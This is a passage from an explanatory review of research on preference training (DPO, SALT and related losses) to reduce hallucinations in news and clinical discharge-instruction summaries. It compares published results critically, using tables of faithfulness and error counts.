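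$$y_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) + \alpha\, p_{\text{blind}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a record says that a patient with pneumonia received antibiotics. After "the patient was given", the blind model might well produce "amoxicillin", a common treatment that the record doesn't mention. Errors of this kind come from the model's own word probabilities, as many real hallucinations do. DPO then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the human-written text to the faulty one.

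With a high $\alpha$, the faulty texts had so little to do with the source that the model could easily tell them from the references, and it ended up no better than after SFT. With a low $\alpha$, the faulty texts were so similar to the references that they caused likelihood displacement, and the model began to repeat itself. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The plots of this behaviour come from a task in which Llama 2 7B described tables, but Duong and colleagues saw similar patterns in summarisation.

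TrueBrief's result with heavy additions fits the upper end of this range, since the model gained nothing from them. Planting a single wrong name in an otherwise identical summary may cause the displacement seen at the lower end.

### One rejected summary or three

One reference can yield many faulty copies, so the JPMorgan researchers tested whether three rejected summaries work better than one. They made the three by paraphrasing one sentence, half of the sentences or all of them.

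They tried two modified losses that use all three at once. One, Add-DPO, adds together the terms for the rejected summaries. The other, PL-DPO, uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two texts to several. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this kind of loss for $n$ rejected texts. With $h_\theta$ as the log-ratio, it is

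$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_{l,i})}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the preferred summary beats all the others. With $n=1$, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss. With three rejected summaries, the probability at the start of training is a quarter, and the loss is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The first step raises the likelihood of the preferred summary with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each rejected one with a weight of 0.25, whereas both weights are 0.5 in DPO. As a rejected summary becomes less likely, its weight shrinks, so training concentrates on those that are still likely under the model.

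The table gives faithfulness scores for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The researchers did not run the modified losses on the largest.

| Parameters | Untrained | SFT | DPO, one rejected | Add-DPO, three | PL-DPO, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | – |

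The researchers conclude that "less is more", because extra rejected summaries add noise and blur the distinction the model should learn. The scores don't establish this. The largest gap is four points, at 0.5 billion parameters, and each score involved has a standard deviation of about four points. The test may also have changed more than the number of summaries, because two of the three rejected summaries had at least half their sentences rewritten, and the earlier comparison suggests that heavier alterations are less useful.

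A further test on the smallest model was consistent with the others, though. The researchers kept the ordinary DPO loss and split each set of three into three separate pairs. This tripled the training data but did no better than using one pair per example.

*MPPO* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. Its best method, which treats the highest-scoring of several answers as preferred and the rest as rejected, did better than training on single pairs. The two results may be compatible, because separately written answers can each have different faults, while three altered copies of one reference repeat much of the same information. On this evidence, making three altered copies of the same summary has no clear benefit, but that doesn't mean one rejected text is always best.

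### Does preference training help larger models less?

In the table, DPO scores two points higher than SFT at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but has no advantage at 3 and 7 billion. The JPMorgan researchers conclude that preference training is most useful for small models. Even for those, using a larger model helped much more. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.81, four points more than the smallest model after DPO. At 3 billion parameters, DPO's summaries were also slightly less complete than SFT's (3.43 out of 5, compared with 3.52).

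A limitation of the metric could explain why the advantage disappears. The researchers tested their faithfulness score on summaries that people had checked for hallucinations. Summaries without hallucinations averaged 0.97, and those with at least one averaged 0.81. If the same averages applied to the 7-billion-parameter model, its score of 0.96 would mean only about 6% of its summaries contained a hallucination. Halving that share would raise the score by about 0.005, which rounding to two decimal places could hide.

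DPO may not have become less effective, even though its advantage shrank. At 0.5 billion parameters, the share of unsupported statements was 25% after SFT and 23% after DPO, a relative reduction of 8%. At 1.5 billion, it was 16% and 14%, a relative reduction of about 12%. At 7 billion, SFT left 4% of statements unsupported, so a reduction of the same proportion would be no more than half a percentage point.

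The base model's strength is closely related to this limit. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 0.95 before either kind of training, so there were few errors left to remove. The metric makes it hard to tell whether DPO removed any of them, and people would have to read the summaries to find out.

The third possibility is that planted errors are too easy for a larger model, which may rarely get a name or a date wrong. Real errors can be quite different, as in one of the example summaries that the JPMorgan researchers publish. The article is about a musician who settled a lawsuit with a photographer, and it mentions one other settlement, with a man at a chiropractor's office. The generated summary refers to earlier settlements "with photographers and a man". This merges two parts of the story, which swapping entities would seldom do.

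Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, tested this possibility more directly. They also used Qwen2.5, but took the errors from the model's own summaries. The model wrote several summaries of an article, split each into statements, checked these against the article and rewrote the faulty summaries. The summary with the highest share of unsupported statements became the rejected text, and the rewritten version of the least faulty one became the preferred text. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using a variant of DPO with an added SFT term, which helps to prevent displacement.

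The next table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on two news collections and one collection of messenger conversations. The scores come from MiniCheck, the small detector described earlier, and are multiplied by 100.

| Training | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 71.5 | 43.7 |
| DPO, planted errors (SCOPE) | 71.3 | 72.1 | 44.0 |
| SFT on the model's corrected summaries | 73.5 | 76.3 | 49.8 |
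| DPO, the model's own errors | 76.1 | 80.6 | 52.3 |

DPO on the model's own errors beat SFT by 2.5 to 4.3 points, so a model of this size can still benefit from preference training. Six people also compared the model's summaries of 80 XSum articles from before and after training. They judged the trained model's summary more faithful in 24% of cases and the original model's in 1%. The rest were ties, including cases in which both summaries had errors.

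The planted errors barely helped in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but their comparison is unfair to SCOPE. They left out its first stage, supervised training on human summaries, because they wanted a method that doesn't need human summaries. Duong and colleagues included that stage in their own experiments and found that planted errors helped larger models. The table shows the average AlignScore.

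| Model | Training | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | SFT | 80.7 | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | SCOPE | 83.7 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | SFT | 81.6 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | SCOPE | 84.2 | 66.0 | 58.7 |

The gains were almost identical at 7 and 13 billion parameters. On XSum and PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, both SFT models started with low scores and gained about 9 to 11 points. On SAMSum they started above 80 and gained about three. Planted errors can therefore work well for a 13-billion-parameter model that still makes many mistakes. SCOPE's XSum summaries moved further from the references, with ROUGE-L falling from 34.9 to 27.6 for the smaller model, but this may not matter because those references are so unreliable.

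Model size had opposite effects in TrueBrief and in Hu and colleagues' experiment. In the latter, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 improved, while the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions became much less faithful. Each model had to find and correct its own errors, and the smaller two probably got worse because they did this badly. Planted errors have an advantage for very small models, because TrueBrief's pairs do not depend on the judgement of the model being trained.

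Results on general questions also suggest that the starting error rate matters more than size. Chaduvula and colleagues found that ordinary DPO reduced hallucinations in only two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-8B. These differ greatly in size but had the highest initial hallucination rates, both above 42%. The researchers say that larger models gained more from F-DPO, which lowered the rate of Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, from 7.2% to 0.8%. But Gemma 2 9B also started at 7.2% and only reached 6.8%, so neither size nor the starting rate can fully explain how much a model gains.

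Very small models do not always benefit either. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 to recognise paraphrases and write sonnets. DPO's gains over well-tuned SFT were small and depended on the task. Neither task measures factual consistency, but the result weakens the case for a general rule that the smallest models gain most.

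For larger summarisers, finding realistic errors is probably more useful than planting more of them. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (2025) does this by training on language model summaries with the unfaithful passages marked. Its most effective method, unlikelihood training, directly lowers the probability of those passages. Some of the clinical experiments also use naturally occurring errors as the rejected text, which brings back the problem of detecting them reliably.

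## Hospital discharge instructions edited by GPT-4

The worst mistake in hospital discharge instructions may be a missing warning, which takes clinical knowledge to recognise, unlike a changed name or date in a news summary. Clinicians rarely have time to label pairs of summaries, so in 2024 a research team had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate the way clinicians edit drafts, then trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on the results. Training on good summaries paired with versions to which GPT-4 had added errors gave both models better results than supervised fine-tuning. But the edits dealt mostly with missing information rather than unsupported statements, and pairs built from corrected summaries made Llama 2 worse.

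### Why clinical preference pairs are scarce

Expert time is the most obvious obstacle. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) asked nurse practitioners which of two hospital summaries the patient's records supported better. Ninety judgements took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need almost 1,700 hours to label 5,000 pairs. Companies that sell clinical software face the same problem. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) draws on data from a company whose product writes notes from recorded consultations. The company had users' ratings and comments on about 22,000 consultations, but only 506 pairs of note sections for which at least two of its clinical experts agreed on a preference.

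Privacy is the other obstacle. US law, mainly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), restricts what hospitals and companies can do with patients' notes, so those who have the data usually can't share it. According to Jeong and colleagues, no public dataset of real clinicians' edits existed yet in late 2026.

### Corrections that clinicians make anyway

Doctors who use software to draft their notes have to check and correct the drafts before signing them. Each correction produces a pair of texts without extra effort, with the draft as the rejected text and the edited version as the preferred one. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, argue that this is the most natural way to collect feedback from experts, because it is part of their normal work.

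The edits came from customers of Abridge, where two of the researchers worked. Ten physicians had recorded 215 consultations with a mobile app, and a small T5 model had summarised short passages of each conversation. The physicians and their scribes then corrected the summaries, with no instructions from the researchers. In one case, a patient told the doctor they had had no further chest pain. The model wrote "chest pain", and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain". On average, only about 6% of the tokens in an edited summary were new, so the edits show what was wrong much more precisely than a preference between two unrelated summaries would.

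A doctor's edit can also add information that the model never had, such as a test result that arrived later or something the patient said off the recording. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of 30,000 edited notes, again from Abridge's product, contain at least one such edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80% of a sample of 20 cases, so the estimate is rough.

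A model trained on these edits may learn to make up similar details. To test this without releasing patients' data, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate edits to summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. They fine-tuned three small models on the edited summaries. The models covered more of what clinicians had written, but their accuracy fell. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy score dropped from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the decline. Nurse practitioners also compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained with unsupported edits undone did at least as well as the original on this measure for nine of the ten stays.

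This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but DPO would carry the same risk, since it also treats the edited text as better. Yao and colleagues did not filter out unsupported edits, but they warned that some edits reflect a user's taste rather than an error in the draft.

### How SALT learns from an edit

Yao and colleagues designed a loss for pairs that differ in only a few words, called *sequence alignment (un)likelihood training* (SALT). A program first lines up the draft and the edited text with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. This divides the tokens into three groups: those in both texts, those only in the preferred text and those only in the rejected text. Training makes the first two groups more likely and the third less likely:

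$$L_{\text{SALT}} = -\alpha_1 \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{both}} \log p_\theta(t) \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{preferred only}} \log p_\theta(t) \;-\; \alpha_3 \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{rejected only}} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(t)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(t)$ is the model's probability for a token, as in the SFT loss, and the three $\alpha$ weights set the importance of each group. The first two terms are ordinary SFT losses. The third is an *unlikelihood* loss, which is small when the model gives the unwanted token a low probability.

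Yao and colleagues illustrate the alignment with an example in which a user changes the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

| Group | Words | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| In both texts | patient, aspirin | More likely |
| Only in the edited text | doesn't, want, to, take | More likely |
| Only in the draft | takes, one, daily | Less likely |

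Suppose that after "patient" the model gives "takes" a probability of 0.6 and "doesn't" 0.05. With equal weights, "takes" adds $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92, to the loss and "doesn't" adds $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.00. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, these terms fall to 0.11 and 0.69. Making "takes" even less likely would then lower the loss only slightly, whereas DPO can keep lowering its loss by making a rejected text ever less likely.

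DPO also treats the shared words differently. The word "patient" cancels out because it opens both texts, but "aspirin" follows different words in each, so DPO raises its probability in the edited text and lowers it in the draft. In a longer note, most of the text after an edit is the same in both versions. Yuan and colleagues found that shared words lose probability in this situation. SALT avoids this by making the shared words more likely.

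This advantage depends on the unedited text being correct. If a doctor overlooks an error, SALT reinforces it as if the doctor had approved it. The alignment also doesn't distinguish the changed words that mattered from those that didn't, so in the example, "one" and "daily" receive the same penalty as "takes".

On the physicians' real edits, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1 after SALT, 38.1 after SFT on the edited texts and 37.9 after the better of two DPO runs. These scores measure similarity to the edited summaries rather than accuracy. The comparison may also be unfair to DPO, because the DPO models seem to have learned very little. On test pairs, they favoured the edited text over the draft 48% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 59% for SALT. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not ask people to evaluate these models' summaries.

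### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as editors

In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) replaced the clinicians with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they call "synthetic experts". The source texts are descriptions of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, and the reference summaries are the discharge instructions that patients received.

They made pairs in two ways, each from about 5,000 records:

- **Adding errors.** The GPT model receives the record and the reference instructions and makes the instructions worse. The reference is the preferred text.
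- **Correcting errors.** A small model, apparently GPT-2, first writes instructions after training on 20,000 other records. The GPT model then improves them, and its version is the preferred text.

In both cases, the prompt asks for a numbered list of edits before the new text. The list should contain equal numbers of additions and omissions, and the new text can be at most five words longer than the original. A replacement counts as one omission and one addition, so changing "high fever" to "mild fever" means omitting "high" and adding "mild".

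One patient had internal bleeding and then a reaction to the blood thinner heparin that put her at high risk of clots. Her instructions told her to seek help at once if she developed chest pain, shortness of breath, palpitations, lightheadedness or abdominal pain. GPT-4 made the instructions worse by removing "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" and adding the names of three conditions from her record, including "blood loss anemia". A doctor judged both omissions harmful, because the patient might ignore those symptoms, and all three additions harmless. GPT-3.5 also removed two warning signs, but most of its additions were the word "Please", and one edited sentence read "Please You will need an INR checked in 2 days".

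The example shows that Mishra and colleagues use "hallucination" in an unusual sense, which covers leaving out something crucial to the patient's care and adding something that is not crucial, even if it is true. Under the prompt, additions come from the record, so the source supports them. Few of these edits would count as hallucinations under the definition of factual consistency used for news and Reddit summaries.

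The preferred texts, however, often contain statements that the source doesn't support. One set of reference instructions tells a patient with bleeding ulcers to take a chewable multivitamin "like Flintstones" and not to drink through a straw. Neither piece of advice appears in the description of his stay. The advice may well be good, but a model that learns to prefer such texts also learns to write advice without evidence in the record. This may be one reason the same dataset lowered faithfulness when Song and colleagues used it for general summaries.

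### What the experts thought of the edits

A doctor and two medical students checked the edits for ten cases. They marked whether each edit had its intended effect, and whether they would rather give the patient the original or the edited instructions.

| | Adding errors: GPT-4 | Adding errors: GPT-3.5 | Correcting: GPT-4 | Correcting: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits that worked (%) | 54 | 33 | 43 | 29 |
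| Additions that worked (%) | 35 | 19 | 52 | 47 |
| Omissions that worked (%) | 72 | 71 | 12 | 8 |
| Edited version preferred (%) | 7 | 7 | 27 | 33 |

The pairs with added errors had reliable labels, since the experts preferred the original 93% of the time. The errors that made the text worse were mainly omissions. Adding irrelevant facts seldom made it worse, partly because of the prompt's confusing request for words that were "medico-legally essential" but "not required for accurate diagnosis and treatment".

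The corrections were much less successful. The experts preferred GPT-4's corrected version only 27% of the time, or in 8 of 30 judgements if all three judged all ten cases. By their standards at least, the labels for these pairs were therefore wrong more often than right. The omissions seem to have been the main problem. In instructions for a heart-surgery patient, GPT-4 removed the advice not to put creams or ointments on the wound, which the doctor did not consider an improvement. GPT-3.5 also removed a warning not to drive for a month. GPT-4's one addition in this case, a sentence naming the operation, did help.

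Ten cases are too few for precise percentages, and the experts disagreed a lot about individual edits. Their agreement on the errors GPT-4 added was barely above chance (kappa 0.13). The 54% figure is therefore weak evidence. The experts agreed much more on which version in these pairs was better (0.73).

Contradictory annotation instructions may explain part of the disagreement. An earlier version of the study, Mishra, Yao and colleagues' *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), includes two students' labels for the patient with ulcers. The students gave opposite labels to seven of eight edits, but their comments mostly agree, and both describe the multivitamin advice as useful or necessary. The annotation guide defines 1 as a harmful edit in one place and as a harmless edit in another, so one student probably read the scale backwards. The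 guide for the 2024 study contains the same contradiction.

### Results with added errors

Mishra and colleagues trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) using both DPO and SALT, and tested the models on 128 records. Two medical students also reviewed 50 summaries. They compared each trained model with its SFT counterpart and had to pick the one that left out or misstated less information that mattered for treatment, with no option to declare a tie. The table shows results for pairs with errors added by GPT-4.

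| Model | Training | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | GPT-4's score (1–10) | Preferred to SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SFT | 34.5 | 31.8 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | DPO | 37.4 | 34.8 | 4.42 | 78 |
| GPT-2 | SALT | 38.6 | 36.5 | 4.60 | 72 |
| Llama 2 | SFT | 38.0 | 35.5 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 40.5 | 36.8 | 6.71 | 60 |
| Llama 2 | SALT | 40.5 | 37.5 | 6.82 | 74 |

Every score improved with both methods. For Llama 2, however, DPO's 60% is a lead of 30 to 20 over 50 summaries, which could easily be chance. SALT's 74%, or 37 to 13, is much harder to attribute to chance. SALT had the higher automatic scores for both models, although the difference in ROUGE-L for Llama 2 was negligible. The students preferred DPO to SFT more often than they preferred SALT to SFT for GPT-2, but less often for Llama 2, so their choices don't show which method is better.

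None of these measures counts unsupported statements separately. ROUGE-L and UMLS-F1 compare the summary with the reference, so a model scores higher when it writes the same standard advice. GPT-4 and the students took the record into account, but they judged missing information as well as false information. GPT-4 had also written the errors in the training data, so it was not an independent judge. The results are good evidence that the models' instructions became more complete or more useful, but weaker evidence that the models invented less.

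Errors added by GPT-3.5 were less helpful. The students preferred the trained models to SFT between 44% and 62% of the time, and SALT did worse than DPO for both models. This is probably because GPT-3.5 made larger edits. Its altered instructions had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.55 with the originals, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4's. When a model rewrites whole sentences, the alignment matches largely unrelated words, and SALT then rewards or penalises the wrong ones.

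The 2023 version used only DPO and errors added by ChatGPT, and its gains were similar but smaller. UMLS-F1 rose from 20.8 to 22.9 for GPT-2 and from 20.2 to 22.1 for Llama 2. Its two annotators attributed most of the harmful edits to omissions.

### Why corrected summaries made Llama 2 worse

Training on pairs with corrected summaries helped GPT-2. With GPT-4's corrections, the students preferred GPT-2's output to the SFT model's 72% of the time after DPO and 74% after SALT. This is surprising because the experts had rarely preferred the corrected texts, but the students and experts answered different questions. A corrected text might contain more of the important facts and still be worse as a set of instructions, for example because it opens with a sentence about surgery.

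Llama 2 got worse with the same pairs.

| Training | GPT-2: ROUGE-L | GPT-2: UMLS-F1 | Llama 2: ROUGE-L | Llama 2: UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.5 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 35.5 |
| DPO, GPT-3.5's corrections | 34.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| SALT, GPT-3.5's corrections | 34.6 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 32.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4's corrections | 34.3 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| SALT, GPT-4's corrections | 37.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 32.0 |

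Mishra and colleagues suggest that the corrections were too simple for Llama 2 because they fixed the mistakes of a weaker model. That would explain why Llama 2 learned nothing useful, but not why its ROUGE-L score fell by more than three points with three of the four kinds of training.

The more likely reason is that the preferred texts were worse than what Llama 2 already wrote. GPT-4 could add at most five words, so the small model had still written most of each corrected summary. Training on these summaries taught Llama 2 to write like the small model. After SALT with GPT-4's corrections, Llama 2 scored 34.7 and 32.0, almost the same as GPT-2 after SFT.

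The difference between the two losses fits this account. SALT rewards every word of the preferred text, including the small model's words that GPT-4 left unchanged. With both editors, it lowered Llama 2's scores more than DPO did. In DPO, the words shared by the preferred and rejected texts partly cancel. DPO still hurt Llama 2 more with GPT-4's light corrections than with GPT-3.5's heavier ones, which could be a sign of likelihood displacement, since the texts in GPT-4's pairs were more alike.

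Pairs with added errors avoid the problem whichever model is being trained, because a clinician wrote the preferred text. Correcting Llama 2's own summaries would also avoid it, as long as the corrections were better than GPT-4's here.

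## Hospital discharge instructions revised with an error detector

When Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4 correct discharge instructions, experts mostly preferred the uncorrected versions, and training on the corrections made Llama 2 worse. In 2026 another team had a model revise its own summaries with the help of an automatic error detector, then used DPO to train it to prefer the revisions. Clinicians found about half as many errors in the trained model's summaries as in the original model's. The test was small, though, and the number of statements that contradicted the source did not fall. In the same experiment, supervised fine-tuning on doctors' own texts nearly doubled the errors.

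### Errors in the doctors' own instructions

The task and the rules for counting errors come from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The source text is the "brief hospital course", the part of a MIMIC-IV discharge summary that describes the stay for other doctors. It averages 552 words. The reference summary is the patient's discharge instructions, which average 113 words and should be in plain language.

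Two sixth-year medical students, both working in a hospital, labelled the errors. For each error, they marked the shortest passage that would have to change and chose from eleven labels. Nine labels were for unsupported facts, such as conditions, procedures and medications, one was for facts that contradict the source, and one was for facts that contradict general medical knowledge. General advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" did not count as an error, even if the source didn't mention it.

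The students marked 286 errors in 100 sets of doctor-written instructions, but most were probably not mistakes. *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the published dataset, explains that a doctor may include information that nobody documented, that is elsewhere in the record or that changed just before discharge. A model trained on such additions still learns to guess, as with the BBC's reference summaries.

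To measure this effect, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the marked passages and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the 100 original instructions or the 100 cleaned ones. In summaries of 20 new sources, the first model made 52 errors and the second made 31. Both left out about 3.7 key facts per summary, so the second model did not reduce errors by including less information. In an invented test case, the source mentioned a suggestion to increase the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, but gave no dose. The first model's summary instructed the patient to take "1000mg twice a day", while the second model's summary gave no dose.

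Overlap with the references would have been a poor guide to quality. LED, an older summariser trained on 20,942 sets of instructions, scored 28.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures this overlap, while GPT-4 scored 22.3 when given no examples. Yet the students rated GPT-4 higher on all five qualities they assessed, including consistency with the source.

Cleaning references by hand is slow, because each student took 12 to 18 minutes to label one summary. Discarding the bad ones isn't practical for hospital records either. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) found some unsupported content in almost every reference for a related task, so it proposes revising references automatically.

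### Turning revisions into preference pairs

Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, revise the model's own summaries instead of the references. Their first method, HDSR (hallucination detection guided self-refinement), works in four steps:

1. The model summarises the hospital course.
2. A detector marks passages in the summary that may be wrong.
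3. The model rewrites the summary, with the source and the marked passages in its prompt.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.

HDSR leaves the model unchanged, so every new summary requires several rounds of writing and checking. *AgenticSum* (2026) also corrects clinical summaries at inference time. The second method, HDSR-PL (for "preference learning"), moves the correction into training. It uses DPO to train the model on pairs of summaries, with the revised version as the preferred text and the first version as the rejected text. The trained model then writes a summary in one pass, without the detector.

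The pairs are on-policy, which avoids a problem in the earlier experiment. There, a weaker model wrote most of the preferred texts, which is one likely cause of Llama 2's decline. The labels are still correct only if the revision is better than the draft.

The revisions change more than accuracy. The prompt includes instructions to add important information that the draft left out, such as a procedure or a new medication, and to prefer terms "exactly as stated" in the source. The first instruction should protect coverage, but the second could teach the model to use medical jargon that patients don't understand, although the prompt for the first draft includes an instruction to avoid jargon. Hegselmann and colleagues rated how plain the language was, but Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues report no such rating.

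### Two imperfect detectors

The first detector uses MedCAT, a program that Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) describe in *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*. MedCAT corrects spelling, then searches the text for names in a database of medical concepts. If a name is ambiguous, such as "hr" (hour or heart rate), MedCAT compares the surrounding words with the contexts in which it has previously found each concept. The detector uses MedCAT to identify concepts in the source and the summary, then flags concepts in the summary that the source doesn't support.

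This comparison is better suited to detecting additions than contradictions. Like UMLS-F1 and MEDCON, simple concept matching doesn't distinguish a disease the patient had from one the doctors ruled out. Kraljevic and colleagues handle negation in a separate step, in which another model classifies each mention.

The second detector is a language model prompted with guidelines for finding errors. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues call it MedAlign and attribute the guidelines to Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023), whose *MedAlign* is a collection of clinicians' requests to an imagined assistant for health records. But the longer versions of the prompt match Hegselmann and colleagues' labelling rules almost word for word. This detector therefore looks for the same kinds of error the clinicians later counted, which may give it an advantage over MedCAT.

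Both approaches had done poorly when Hegselmann and colleagues tested similar detectors on 100 generated summaries. Their detector based on MedCAT had a recall of 20% and a precision of 3.4%, so it missed most of the errors, and nearly everything it flagged was acceptable to the students. GPT-4 with the labelling rules had a recall of 21.5% and a precision of 13%. Later work, including *MedHal* (2025), has used the same labelled summaries to test new detectors.

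False alarms do less damage here than they would if a program deleted every flagged passage, because the revision prompt instructs the model to keep flagged passages that are accurate.

### What the clinicians found

For Llama 3.1 8B, two clinicians marked errors in each summary without knowing which method had produced it, and resolved their disagreements. Two clinicians also rated each summary from 1 to 5. For relevance, a summary scores 5 on the benchmark's scale if it has all the key points, 4 if one is missing and 3 if two are missing.

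| Model and method | Errors | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| SFT on doctors' instructions | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revision, no detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.20 |
| Revision, MedCAT | 25 | 4.08 | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Revision, prompted detector | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
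| DPO on MedCAT revisions | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |

SFT made the summaries more fluent but much less accurate, as one would expect from these references. The paper doesn't state how many summaries the error counts cover, but it was probably 20, because the benchmark has 20 sources for generated summaries and all the ratings are consistent with averages of 40 scores, two per summary. In that case, the SFT model averaged 2.85 errors per summary, nearly the same as the rate of 2.86 in the doctors' own instructions. The match may be this close partly by luck, since different people counted the errors.

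Revision alone did not reduce the number of errors, but it made the summaries much more complete. Adding an error detector lowered the count to 25 or 22, depending on the detector, but made the summaries slightly less relevant. DPO then lowered the count to 15, even though the preferred texts in its training pairs came from the MedCAT process, whose summaries of the test sources had 25 errors. DPO can do this because it doesn't simply imitate the preferred texts, so a modest average difference within the pairs can produce a larger change in the model.

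The trained model also covered more key points than the original, with a relevance rating of 3.90 compared with 3.23. Many of the methods tested on news and Reddit posts improved accuracy but lost detail. The instruction to add missing information is a likely reason for the better result. However, the trained model did not learn everything from the revisions, and its fluency rating was the same as the original's.

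GPT-5's summaries covered more key points than those of the prompted Llama, which gave it more chances to make errors. Its 36 errors therefore don't show that it is a worse summariser than an 8-billion-parameter model. The clinicians may also have been strict, since Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators found only nine errors in 20 summaries by the older GPT-4, which had almost the same prompt. Error counts from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

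Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues also trained two smaller models. A single clinician counted the errors, and language models rated the quality.

| Model | Errors before | Errors after DPO | Average quality before | Average quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 13 | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 13 | 4.51 | 4.58 |

The Llama model's errors fell by half, while Gemma's fell by only two. Gemma made fewer errors to begin with, so this fits the evidence from news summaries that models with high initial error rates tend to improve most.

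### Fewer additions, but as many contradictions

The total for Llama 3.1 8B hides a difference between kinds of error.

| Method | Unsupported conditions | Unsupported procedures | Unsupported medications | Other unsupported facts | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| SFT | 15 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Revision, no detector | 10 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Revision, MedCAT | 7 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
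| Revision, prompted detector | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| DPO on MedCAT revisions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

DPO reduced unsupported facts from 21 to 7, including a drop in unsupported conditions from 8 to 3. But contradicted facts stayed at 8 and made up more than half of the remaining errors. The paper's discussion of error types doesn't mention this. It describes unsupported conditions, procedures and medications as the majority of the prompted model's errors, but they account for only 11 of 29.

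The other rows don't fit the seemingly obvious explanation that MedCAT has difficulty with negation. Revision with MedCAT left only one contradicted fact, and revision with no detector left two. If the training sources were similar, the preferred summaries contained far fewer contradictions than the rejected ones, but DPO still didn't teach the model to avoid contradictions.

A more plausible explanation is that a model can avoid additions through a general habit, such as not naming a diagnosis unless the source does, but has to read the particular record correctly to avoid contradicting it. During revision, the model compares its draft with the source and can notice a misreading. After DPO, it writes the summary in a single pass, without this check. Hegselmann and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Llama 2 on cleaned instructions. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7,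 but contradictions rose from 3 to 4.

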